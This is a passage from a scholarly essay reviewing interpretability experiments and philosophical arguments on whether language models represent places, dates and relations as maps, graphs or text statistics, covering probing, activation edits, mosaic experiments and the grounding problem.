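Fixed vectors therefore account for a large share of the original scores. Barenholtz also found that the vectors of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred" were closer to those of eastern places, and the vectors of American universities' names were closer to those of western places. Although none of these words is a coordinate, comparing a place's vector with theirs gives a good deal of information about where the place is.

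Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates. They do match on *R*², but Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. *R*² depends on squared errors, so a few very large ones can outweigh many accurate predictions. Pythia's predictions seem to be usually much closer but occasionally far off, perhaps because it sometimes confuses places that share a name. The article vectors can't make that mistake, since Barenholtz matched each name to the right article in advance. For a typical place, even the smaller language model improves a lot on word counts.

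Barenholtz's second argument is that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right countries and people into the right centuries. Predicting that each place lies at the average location of places in its country gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The equivalent method for centuries gives 1.00 after rounding. Perfect predictions would score 1, so knowing where places lie within their countries can add only 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude. Any large gain in *R*² therefore has to come from better sorting, whether or not the model has a map.

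A fairer test compares places within the same country, where knowing the country is no help. A perfect map would give a correlation of 1 between predicted and true positions. Llama-2 gave 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. None of the representations put people from the same century in a meaningful order, with correlations of at most 0.12 on the full test set.

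But the first probe understates what Llama-2's activations contain, because the researchers fitted it to reduce errors across the whole world. Barenholtz also subtracted from the activations everything that country membership could predict, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what the fixed vectors could predict beyond the country. Llama-2's activations therefore seem to contain some detailed geography that a linear probe can't recover from GloVe. Gurnee and Tegmark's score of 0.80 for places in the US also suggests detailed geography, since all of those places are in one country. But Barenholtz did not analyse them, and knowing the state could account for much of that score, just as knowing the country accounts for much of the worldwide score.

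Barenholtz also left out whole continents when fitting the probes, and every representation then did worse than a constant guess. When the probe on Llama-2 was fitted without the Americas, its median error there was 153 degrees of longitude, enough to put New York in western China. This is a severe test, because the probe has to produce longitudes far outside the range on which it was fitted. If the vectors' components are waves, as Karkada and colleagues argue, a weighted sum that follows a straight scale over Europe and Asia need not continue straight across the Atlantic. The failure is good evidence that the model has no simple pair of coordinates that a probe can read, but much weaker evidence that it has no map.

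The language models did better at predicting dates. When Barenholtz left out each fifth of the death years in turn, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the fixed vectors scored below zero. The success is modest, but word counts did not reproduce it.

### Moving a city

These comparisons don't show whether the models use the information. Chen, Gan and colleagues tried to find out in *More than Correlation* (2023), using two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They wrote that Gurnee and Tegmark had not linked the map to the model's behaviour. This is true of the coordinates that the probes read, but not of the single neurons.

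In their first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. They then changed an earlier layer until a probe read more accurate coordinates from it. The classifier became more accurate, while random changes made no difference. When they moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and the score for Japan fell. These shifts were too small to change the classifier's answer.

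Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant because it tests the model's own output. They gave GPT-Neo unfinished sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and edited the activation for the city's name in layer 12. Edits that made the city's coordinates more accurate raised the share of correct answers by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits that made them less accurate lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already near its best, so better coordinates could hardly help.

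That may be so, but the large drop is hard to interpret. The experimenters pushed each activation away from the right location for 80 steps, without requiring it to encode a real place. The result may be unlike anything the later layers have processed, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to geography. For this experiment, the paper doesn't report the effect of an equally large edit in an unrelated direction. It would be more informative to edit each activation to encode a real place in another country and count how often the model names that country. Even that wouldn't test for a map, since a model can name a country without representing where it is.

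Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, Chen and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes read the coordinates more accurately than linear ones. They trained some probes to minimise distance along the Earth's surface instead of errors in degrees, and edits guided by these probes helped the country classifier somewhat more in DeBERTa. They take this as a sign that the models represent the Earth's geometry, but the edits are at least as likely to have worked better because the researchers had built that geometry into the probes.

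### Changing a birth year

Interventions on dates give clearer results. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in a model's activations that predict the number it gives when asked for a birth year, a latitude or a population. They then added different amounts of each direction to the activations. Without intervention, Llama-2-13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As the researchers added more of one birth-year direction, its answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012.

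The study summarised such results with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the stated number never moves the wrong way as the edit gets stronger. The correlation averaged 0.84 for birth years but only 0.55 for longitude, even though longitude was easy to read from the activations (*R*² of at least 0.79). Elevation was hard to read (*R*² of 0.43), but editing the activations along its direction changed the stated height very reliably, with a correlation of 0.88. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an edit can control a property.

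The edits also had large side effects. In Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property the researchers meant to change and 0.53 for the others. Some side effects are reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later, but an edit to a birth year should not change the population of a town. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of these directions stand for something like "larger number", which the model then turns into a year or a height depending on the question. The gap between the two correlations was wider in the 13B model, which may therefore have more specific directions.

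These experiments show that a direction affects the answer to a question about one thing. A map or a timeline should also help with comparisons between things. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, and pushed the activation for the second name along a direction that predicts birth years. In Llama-3-8B, this changed the answer much more often than a random push did, and the same was true for death years.

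For latitude, the push had little more effect than a random one. With its best prompt, the model correctly identified which of two places lies further north 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, although it had stated the latitude of each place correctly when asked. A probe could still predict latitude from its activations with an *R*² above 0.8. The model apparently made little use of this information to answer an obvious question about latitude, which is close to what Davis predicted. Newer models may well do better.

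The results for birth years are also limited because El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, whether the intervention moved the year earlier or later. Suppose the model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether Cristiano was born before Messi. If it compares the two dates, moving Messi's birth year later should never change the answer to "no", and moving it earlier should do so only once it is earlier than Cristiano's.

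### Objects described in a prompt

Geography hardly changes from one text to another, so a model can store it in its weights. A model given the sentence "The cup is above the table" has to construct the layout while reading, as Othello-GPT does with the board. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied how a small Llama-3.2 model represents such descriptions, using 61 objects and the relations above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

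Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. The researchers then asked whether the directions for these relations fit together as directions in space do. "Left" should be the reverse of "right", and "above" plus "left" should give the direction for "diagonally above and left". In a three-dimensional summary of the activations, the directions nearly fit together this way. For relations in a plane, the sums were on average 6 degrees from the directions they should match.

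In the full activations, the average angle was about 67 degrees, where unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. "Left" was still close to the reverse of "right", at 15 degrees, but "in front" was 84 degrees from the reverse of "behind", which makes them nearly unrelated. Some of the neat geometry comes from using a three-dimensional summary, which discards whatever doesn't fit its axes. The paper doesn't show that the later layers respond only to those three dimensions, which is what would make the dimensions the format in Mallory's sense.

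To test use, Tehenan and colleagues added one of the directions to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. They counted a success if the answer named the direction they had added:

| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 74.3%. The researchers suggest that "in front of" was harder because it is spread over several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, was by far the worst.

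A more basic problem is that the edit came just before the model answered, and the answer was the name of the relation. Adding the direction for "above" may have made the model more likely to write "above" without moving anything in a represented scene. Suppose the prompt places a book to the left of a cup and the cup above a table. If an edit moved the cup below the table, a model with a coherent layout should also change its answer about whether the book is higher than the table. Nobody tested such indirect consequences.

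*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) comes closer, because its tasks require a model to keep track of spatial states over several steps. The experimenters replaced activations in the middle layers with those for a different spatial state, and the model's outputs shifted towards the path that would follow from the new state. This shift is better evidence than a changed word, because the experimenters did not supply the path directly. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the last layers, much as edits to Othello boards stop working near the output. Removing the most important spatial features also reduced accuracy by 29% in orientation tasks, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

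### How far each view can go

If a simple readout of a network's activations is enough to show a world model, Llama-2 has a world model of places and dates. The readout is accurate at the scale of continents and centuries but poor for locations within New York City. On this view, the dispute is whether the model counts as learned. That is a matter of degree, because fixed vectors based on word counts achieve most of the score, and the language models add precision and some geography within countries.

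According to the arguments for maps, a map should provide much more, namely free rides and relations that all update together. None of these studies changed a city's location in the model and then checked its distances to several other cities. The weak result for comparing latitudes suggests that at least one model lacked even the simplest of these benefits. Llama-2's map could still have the right format, but the evidence so far is a picture that the researchers drew from many separate activations.

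For those who judge by content and use, it doesn't matter that the map came from word counts, because a state's origin doesn't prevent a model from using it as a location. Whether the state's content is then geography or a pattern in text is still disputed. Their strongest case is the birth year, since pushing the state along a direction makes the stated year later or earlier, depending on which way it is pushed. The side effects are a problem for this view in particular, because Harding's tests require an edit to leave other properties almost unchanged, and a direction that also raises populations may represent size in general. The case for place is weaker, because the edits to longitude were unreliable and the edits by Chen and colleagues mostly damaged the model.

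For the combined view, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes the edits by Chen and colleagues as strengthening or weakening the match between the activations and real geography. If performance rises and falls with the match, the match seems to be success-relevant. But the model could name a city's country by responding to that city's activation alone, as a vervet monkey responds to a single alarm call.

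Comparing birth years is the most promising case for exploitation because the right answer depends on a relation between two people. But El-Shangiti and colleagues shifted the representation of only one person, so the model may compare two positions on a timeline or may only have learned to associate certain names with early or late dates. Shifting both representations by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations.

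## Links or coordinates: an experiment that tests format

The experiments on places and dates couldn't determine whether language models compute with positions or store separate facts, since both often lead to the same answer. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) designed an intervention that should produce different answers depending on the format. They studied relations that a prompt had just introduced, such as those in a small family, and concluded that models mostly store them as separate links.

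### Two statements and a question

Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things. For example, after reading "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", a model had to answer whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The experimenters used 14 versions of the task, in four families:

- *family trees*, as in the example;
- *orderings*, such as who is taller, who is whose boss or which building is further north;
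- *signed interactions*, such as genes that activate or repress one another;
- *equivalence*, such as variables that are equal or unequal.

The experiment tested 11 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 series, whose weights anyone can download. The models had from about 600 million to 70 billion weights and were given no worked examples or extra training. In most versions of the experiment, models with more than about ten billion weights reliably inferred relations that the prompt hadn't stated.

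The models did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Word counts can place Paris near Lyon, but nobody has written about how "axs" compares in height with "bpy". The models must therefore have worked out these relations from the prompt.

### Names and roles

When a transformer answers a question about two statements, all the information it can use from them comes from its activations at their tokens. Qin and colleagues recorded these activations for several prompts and combined parts of them into what they call a *mosaic*. They then asked the model questions with its activations for the statements replaced by the mosaic. The method needs no probe, because the model itself uses the altered activations to answer.

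They first used it to study how a model connects a name with a place in the family. The control prompt was about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the donor prompt was "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". They replaced the control activations at the first "Beth" with the donor activations at the first "Eve". If the model stores a relation by tagging a person with it, Eve's activations should contain the tag "has mother Daisy", and the model should still name Daisy as Eve's mother. But if the model has a structure of roles and attaches a name to each, Eve should take Beth's role.

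The model treated Alice as Eve's mother. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, even though the second statement still contained Beth's name. So the model seems to represent the daughter in the first statement and the mother in the second as one person. When asked to name Alice's daughter, it split its probability between Beth and Eve, as we would expect if both names were attached to the same role.

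A model that only remembered word order would behave differently, because the mosaic would then amount to "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", in which Eve has no daughter. In two further experiments, Qin and colleagues swapped the information about where "Alice" and "Beth" appeared in the text, and the answers hardly changed.

Names and roles also combine by addition. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and Daisy's is (5, 1) when a prompt makes her the grandmother and (5, 4) when it makes her the granddaughter. The difference, (0, 3), depends on the roles and not on Daisy. If Alice's activation is (2, 1) and Carol's is (7, 4), adding (0, 3) to Alice's and subtracting it from Carol's gives (2, 4) and (7, 1), so the two should swap roles. When the experimenters did this with real activations, most models answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped.

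The exceptions were in orderings such as east and west. Qin and colleagues suspect that tokens after the names still held copies of the original information. The equivalence tasks couldn't test the idea, since exchanging *x* and *z* makes no difference when *x* = *y* and *y* = *z*.

### Carol's place in two families

The model could represent a role as a point in a network of links or as a location in a coordinate system. With links, it would keep the two stated relations separate and combine them only when a question requires it. With coordinates, it would work out each person's location while reading, as a walker tracks position by adding up steps, so Carol's location would already reflect both relations.

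To distinguish these formats, Qin and colleagues used a donor prompt that differed from the control only in its first relation:

- *control:* "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol."
- *donor:* "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol."

Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the control prompt and Alice's sister in the donor prompt. The experimenters took the activations for the final words, "has daughter Carol", from the donor and left the rest as they were. A coordinate system that only counts generations down from Alice shows what should happen:

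| | Alice | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Donor | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mosaic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that used these coordinates would put Carol in Alice's generation, as the donor prompt does. It should also have trouble answering whether Beth is Carol's mother, although both prompts state that she is, because the mosaic puts Carol a generation above Beth. If the model stores links instead, the swap should change nothing. The donor activations would contain only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts, and combining it with the control's first link would still make Carol a granddaughter.

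The answers mostly matched the control prompt, as expected if the model uses links, and this held across tasks and across the models that could do them. The swap is like overwriting one entry in a table of distances between towns. It tests the format through the model's own operations, as Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's account requires.

There were exceptions, most clearly in family trees. When the experimenters swapped the control and donor prompts, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter, which was true only in the prompt that supplied the last few activations. With the same mosaic, it answered another question according to the other prompt. Llama-3.1-70B also departed from the pattern, but with the prompts in their original roles.

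Coordinates explain the results better than the idea that the transferred activations contained a copy of the link between Alice and Beth. A copied link would account for the answers about Alice and Carol, but the swap also disrupted the model's answer about Beth and Carol, whose relation was the same in both prompts. With coordinates that count generations, the mosaic would have Beth at −1 and Carol at 2, which is too far apart for a mother and daughter.

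Plots of Llama-3.1-70B's activations fit a mixture of the two formats. At the word for the second relation, the activations depended on both relations, but at Carol's name they depended mainly on the latest one. Qin and colleagues don't know why a model relies on one source of information for some questions and the other for different questions.

The best evidence for coordinates comes, oddly, from families. Heights and compass directions seem much better suited to a single scale, but the models mostly used links for those too. The experimenters noticed occasional shifts towards the donor's answers in some orderings, but these were hard to interpret. If Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, we can't tell whether Alice is taller than Carol, but the models didn't reliably answer "Unknown".

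The result counts against a single coordinate system for the whole family, but it doesn't rule out distances or directions within each link. A model could store Carol's position relative to Beth, for example as "one generation down", and add up such steps when asked. In this experiment it would count as a model with links, because the relative position is the same in both prompts.

The prompts were also very short. With two links, a model has to combine them only once, so working out locations in advance saves little. With 20 links, a model that waited for the question would have far more work to do at that point, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to do it. Longer chains might therefore favour coordinates, or they might be too hard for a model that can't write out intermediate steps.

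### A false memory in one direction

Qin and colleagues next studied how models get from a name to a role and back. A transformer's attention computes *keys* and *values* from each activation. Later tokens use the keys to find the activation and retrieve its values. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model could use the name "Beth" to retrieve a role, follow the link to the mother's role, and use that role to retrieve a name. It would need some keys that encode names, paired with values that encode roles, and other keys that encode roles, paired with values that encode names.

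To test this, the experimenters replaced selected keys and values with their averages over 100 sets of names, which removed the information about names. Models could still answer when that information remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones. They failed when it remained only in the values of earlier layers and the keys of later ones. In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, or 1% of the total, were enough to support the answers. Others could also support them, since the discarded keys and values worked by themselves at some stages of the procedure.

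The experimenters then took the values that the model uses to get from Alice's role to a name and replaced them with the corresponding values for Daisy. After this edit, the model's answers did not fit any single family tree, because it still answered Beth when asked who Alice's daughter was, but answered Daisy when asked who Beth's mother was.

This contradiction doesn't help to decide whether models store relations as links or coordinates. Coordinates can't produce inconsistent distances, but the edit didn't change the relations among the roles. It changed only the name that the model retrieved for one of them. A system with perfect coordinates could make the same mistake if it found the right location for Alice but the wrong name was stored there. The false memory is still good evidence that models use separate lookups for the two directions.

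The wording of the question matters too. A model can answer "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" by looking up the roles of both names and comparing them, without retrieving any name. When Qin and colleagues edited the keys that lead from Alice's name to a role, the model's output affirmed both that Beth's mother was Daisy and that Daisy's daughter was Beth. Similar edits didn't always work as expected in other tasks, perhaps because the models stored the same information in several places.

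### Where coordinates do appear

Other networks do seem to form coordinates. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 networks on a million grids of 16 places with random two-letter names. One network learned from random walks, written as alternating names and compass directions. A linear probe could read each place's coordinates from that network's eighth layer with an *R*² of about 0.93.

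The experimenters then set the activations for all the earlier direction words to zero. The network could almost never complete a loop of four or more steps when they did this in the early layers, but always could when they did it from the eighth layer on. Networks trained to produce shortest paths depended on the direction words throughout, which fits the poor coherence of the taxi networks trained on shortest routes.

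This intervention shows that by the eighth layer the network had moved the information it needed out of the direction words, but not that it had turned that information into coordinates. The activations for the places could instead have stored links to their neighbours. The evidence for coordinates therefore still comes from the probe, and a mosaic experiment on this network would be a better test.

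A model can also form a coordinate-like layout without being able to make much use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models random walks over a grid of unrelated words such as "city" and "wing". As the walk got longer, distances among the words' activations came to match distances on the grid. They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down, and asked them to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was only about 40%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty.

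It may matter whether a model finds the relations in its prompt or has learned them in training. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorise which pairs of points in a graph are linked. If Φ(*u*) is the vector for point *u*, a network could score a possible link between *u* and *v* in two ways:

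- *lookup:* Φ(*u*)ᵀ*W*Φ(*v*), where the vectors are unrelated and the weights *W* list the links;
- *geometry:* Φ(*u*)ᵀΦ(*v*), where the vectors themselves are arranged so that points close together in the graph have similar vectors.

The lookup contains only the links in the training data, while the geometry also carries information about points that never occurred together. The networks tended to learn the geometry, even when it was no more compact than the lookup. They could then find paths from the centre of a large star-shaped graph to endpoints for which they had never been trained on a path. Earlier networks had failed at this task, even on small graphs, when the graph was given in the prompt.

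Prompts can also lead to formats other than links. In *Context Is King* (2026), the activations for the same tokens formed a cycle or a branching tree, depending on the rule stated in the prompt, and the larger models used this arrangement to answer. The preference for links that Qin and colleagues found may therefore depend on the task and on how the prompt presents the relations.

### Is a graph a cognitive map?

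Qin and colleagues call what they found a cognitive map, although they describe it mainly as a graph. They use "cognitive map" broadly, to mean an internal representation that captures recurring structure and supports behaviour beyond direct experience. Many researchers who study navigation use the term more narrowly. Chrastil and Warren (2014) write in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* that people commonly take a cognitive map to be globally consistent knowledge of distances and directions in one coordinate system.

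Chrastil and Warren doubt that human navigation relies mainly on such a map. In their experiment, volunteers explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then walked from one object to another, sometimes around a new barrier. On about 90% of successful trials with a barrier, they took a route they had never walked, so they hadn't just memorised routes. They also tended to choose the shorter of two routes with equally many junctions, which requires some knowledge of distance. But in an earlier study in the same maze, people who tried to walk straight to an object were off by about 70 degrees on average, compared with 90 for guessing. Chrastil and Warren conclude that people learn a *labelled graph*, in which links have rough local distances or angles that needn't be consistent across the whole graph.

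By the narrow definition, neither these volunteers nor most of the models in the mosaic experiments have a cognitive map. But usage varies even in this field. *Mind Meets Space* (2025) treats the coordinate system and the graph as rival hypotheses about the form of a cognitive map, and *Metric information in cognitive maps* applies "map" to any integrated knowledge from which someone can infer new routes. Behaviour may not reveal which form a person has. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* points out that a labelled graph could become so accurate that a person using it would point to unseen objects just as well as a person with a coordinate map does.

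If the criteria for a world model are content and use, it is easy to accept that these models have one. Their states carry information about who is related to whom, that information guides their answers, and the same structure works for new names. Under these criteria, it does not matter whether the models combine the relations while reading or afterwards.

Anyone who requires a map's format has to decide which features of maps matter. A graph provides free rides, since a system can use the nine links in a chain of ten generations to derive the other 36 relations between pairs. Changing one link also changes every answer that depends on it, because the system hasn't stored those answers separately. A graph has about the right structure for a family, so it meets the requirement that a format's built-in constraints match those of the domain.

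A graph can store contradictory claims about age or height. For example, it can store "Alice is older than Bella", "Bella is older than Cara" and "Cara is older than Alice", though no three positions on a scale of ages could represent all three. Qin and colleagues didn't give the models enough relations to form such a loop, so their experiments don't show whether the models would reject one. Someone who values maps mainly because they prevent contradictions has good reason not to use the label.

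The combined view requires an exploited correspondence. The mosaics provide part of the evidence for one, since the answers depend on how the models combine relations. But a link might be a separate activation that stands for "daughter of", as a word does, rather than a relation between the activations for two roles.

Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, object to the term "cognitive map" for a different reason. They find that researchers use it to mean a pattern in behaviour, an ability such as navigation, the job of a brain region, a kind of representation and a whole theory. The title refers to the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't include a small cake as an ingredient. Similarly, an inner map does little to explain navigation if something in the head must already know how to read maps.

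The mosaic experiments partly explain how a model reads its supposed map, by identifying keys and values that connect names with roles. The step in between, where the model follows the links from one role to another, remains unexplained.

Guest and Martin also say that anyone who uses "cognitive map" for a kind of representation must explain why it is like a map and not like language. This is hard to do here because Qin and colleagues compare the models to a classical symbol-processing machine and draw each link as a symbol, a relation and another symbol, much like a short sentence. The experiments give no reason to prefer the map. The experiment with Eve shows that both statements share a single role for Beth, so the model has more than two unconnected sentences, but a language of thought could also connect them by using one mental word in both.

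## Whether the representation is about the world or about text

The families in the mosaic experiments existed only in the prompts, so nobody had to ask whether the models were representing real people. But anyone who says that an activation represents a disc on a board or the capital of a country needs some reason to think that it doesn't just represent a fact about the network's training text.

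### A board or a class of move lists

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so whatever correlates with the board also correlates with something about the list of moves. Suppose a probe reads from an activation that the disc on D5 is white. The activation might represent the disc, or it might represent that the list so far belongs to a class of lists that all allow the same legal continuations.

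Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the general problem to Jerry Fodor and explain it with a brain state that a dog triggers. The dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image triggers the brain state, so the brain state correlates with every stage. Correlation alone can't show which stage it is about. For Othello-GPT, the stages include the board position, the list of moves and the tokens.

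Tracking the board is not quite equivalent to tracking the legal continuations. Late in an Othello game, every row, column and diagonal through D5 may be full. No later move can then turn over the disc on D5 or use it to trap other discs. If two boards differ only in the colour of that disc, they allow the same continuations. A network that tracked only continuations would not need to distinguish these boards, though a person counting discs at the end of the game would. Researchers could check whether probes still read the colour of such discs accurately.

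Even if Othello-GPT keeps track of discs that no longer affect any move, this might not show that its representation is about the board rather than about text. *Teleosemantic* theories tie a state's content to what evolution or learning selected it for. Training rewarded Othello-GPT only for predicting moves, and tracking these discs never improved a prediction, so the network's success with them could be a by-product.

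The interventions are clearer evidence that the network represents the board. When researchers edited its activations to encode boards that no legal game could produce, its predictions matched those boards. The edited activations therefore can't stand for a class of legal move lists. They could still stand for a set of continuations, but the obvious way to work out that set is to put the discs on a board and apply the rules. So the board is at least the better description for predicting what the network will do.

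Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also argue that the representation is about the board. On their account, the directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" have the function of carrying information about the board because they survived training by helping the network predict legal moves. However, the directions helped only because the board affects which moves are legal, so the training history does not determine whether their function is to carry information about the board or about legal moves.

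Whether an Othello position belongs to "the world" or to "text" seems to be largely a question of words, and the answer may not matter much. The moves and the rules determine the position, so two people can play by post without owning a board. The main network learned from computer-generated games, so there were no physical discs for it to represent correctly or incorrectly. But Othello is a poor guide to language models, because people often write false things about the world, while a legal list of moves can't give a false position.

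### The octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether a system that knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the same difficulty in neural networks the *vector grounding problem*. They ask how vectors can refer to things in the world without people interpreting them that way.

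Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never had any way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

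Bender and Koller expected their octopus, which learns language only by intercepting messages between two islands, to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they discuss a version in which nobody on the islands notices that the octopus is writing the replies. This version no longer shows that a system that learns only from text must perform badly. It relies on the intuition that even perfect replies could be meaningless.

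One answer is that the octopus does have a link to coconuts, through the people who wrote about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. An anonymous correspondent quoted in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) compares language models to blind people, who know about the visual world from what sighted people tell them. But a blind person can touch and hear many of the things that others describe, whereas a model trained only on text depends on other people's words for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this difference is substantial.

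Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that the link between text and the world is often weak. People write about absent, past, possible and fictional things, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

Another answer comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a name can refer to something through a chain of use that goes back to when the thing was first named. Millière and Buckner describe Mandelkern and Linzen as arguing that a language model's words could refer in this way if the model counts as part of a linguistic community. If so, "Warsaw" in a model's output refers to the city. But a word could inherit its reference even if nothing inside the model represented the city, so this argument doesn't establish what any activation represents.

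### Correspondence as a side effect

Some philosophers have tried to answer the octopus argument by appealing to structural correspondences, which might let a model's states represent things without direct contact with them.

Williams agrees that this is possible but warns that the match with the world may be a side effect. Williams's example is a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional space of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest but statistically significant. However, people also use words for similar colours in similar ways, so the models might rely only on a match between their activations and how words like "turquoise" and "navy" are used. The activations would then match the colours too, even if that match did nothing to explain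 the models' success.

To distinguish these explanations, Williams imagines a case in which the world changes and the text doesn't. Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while the news hardly spreads. Most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a language model that nobody has retrained. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on its task:

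| Task | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | Correct | Wrong |
| Predict what people write | Correct | Correct |

Redescribing the model's task does not change its weights, activations or answer. But the description determines whether the model has failed, and so affects which correspondence can explain its success.

Williams looks to the model's training to decide which description is right. In next-token prediction, the model pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a share *q* of texts continue with "Warsaw" and the rest with "Kraków". If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of *p* and "Kraków" the remainder, its average penalty is

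−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. If 90% of texts say "Warsaw", a model that gives "Warsaw" 90% has an average penalty of about 0.33. A model that gives the true answer, "Kraków", 90% has a penalty of about 2.08. Where the government actually sits doesn't appear in the formula.

A model trained only in this way therefore has the task of producing probable text, but some of its states may still be about the world. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might first retrieve a country's real capital and then adjust it to predict that person's answer.

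Williams proposes an experiment to test this. Sydney probably occurs with Australia more often than Canberra does, and Lagos with Nigeria more often than Abuja does. Experimenters could edit a layer so that its layout matches either the real capitals or these word associations more closely, and see which edit improves the model more. They should measure improvement by how much more probable the model's text becomes if it was trained only on prediction, and by how much more accurate its answers become if it was trained to give true ones.

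The experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved cities' coordinates falls short of this standard. They judged models trained only on prediction by whether their answers were true, and they never tested the alternative that the models' representations match word statistics.

Even the proposed experiment could rule out only crude word associations, not the richer statistics that a language model is good at learning. People may mention Sydney with Australia more often than any other city, but they nearly always write "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is". A model that had learned which words follow whole phrases would therefore do better when its layout matched the real capitals.

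### What compression favours

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction alone can sometimes select for states about the world. There are many ways to describe each fact, so a network has less to store if it learns the facts instead of every description. For example, 50 ways of naming the capitals of 200 countries give 10,000 sentences. A network could memorise them all, or it could learn 50 sentence patterns and the capital of each country.

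This is a good reason to expect a network to represent something more abstract than particular sentences. But if Poland moved its capital to Kraków, pairing Poland with Warsaw would still compress the existing text best. Compression favours whatever best accounts for what people write, which may be their shared beliefs rather than the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this argument the more controversial of their two, and limit it to certain domains. It works best for games like Othello, where a legal record always matches the position it describes.

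### Training on human preferences

Chatbots usually receive further training after learning to predict text. In a common method, people compare two answers and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simple case in which the judges care only about factual accuracy. Training then strengthens some internal states because they help the model give true answers. These states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the world, even if the model still makes mistakes.

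Williams reaches a similar conclusion. Prediction training penalises a false answer only if it is also improbable text, whereas training on human judgements can penalise an answer because it is false.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, disagrees. It concludes that the activations of models trained only on prediction represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts what they represent toward the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of answers. The Kraków case shows why the claim about fine-tuning is plausible. Judges who haven't heard about the move will always prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków", so training will strengthen whatever states produce "Warsaw".

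The frog example seems to support this conclusion. Williams, following Shea, says that the frog's task is to catch flies or food, because that is what reinforced its snapping. When it snaps at something that isn't food, it gains nothing. We can apply the same test to a chatbot by looking at what its training rewards. When an answer is true but the judges don't believe it, the reward goes to the answer they do believe.

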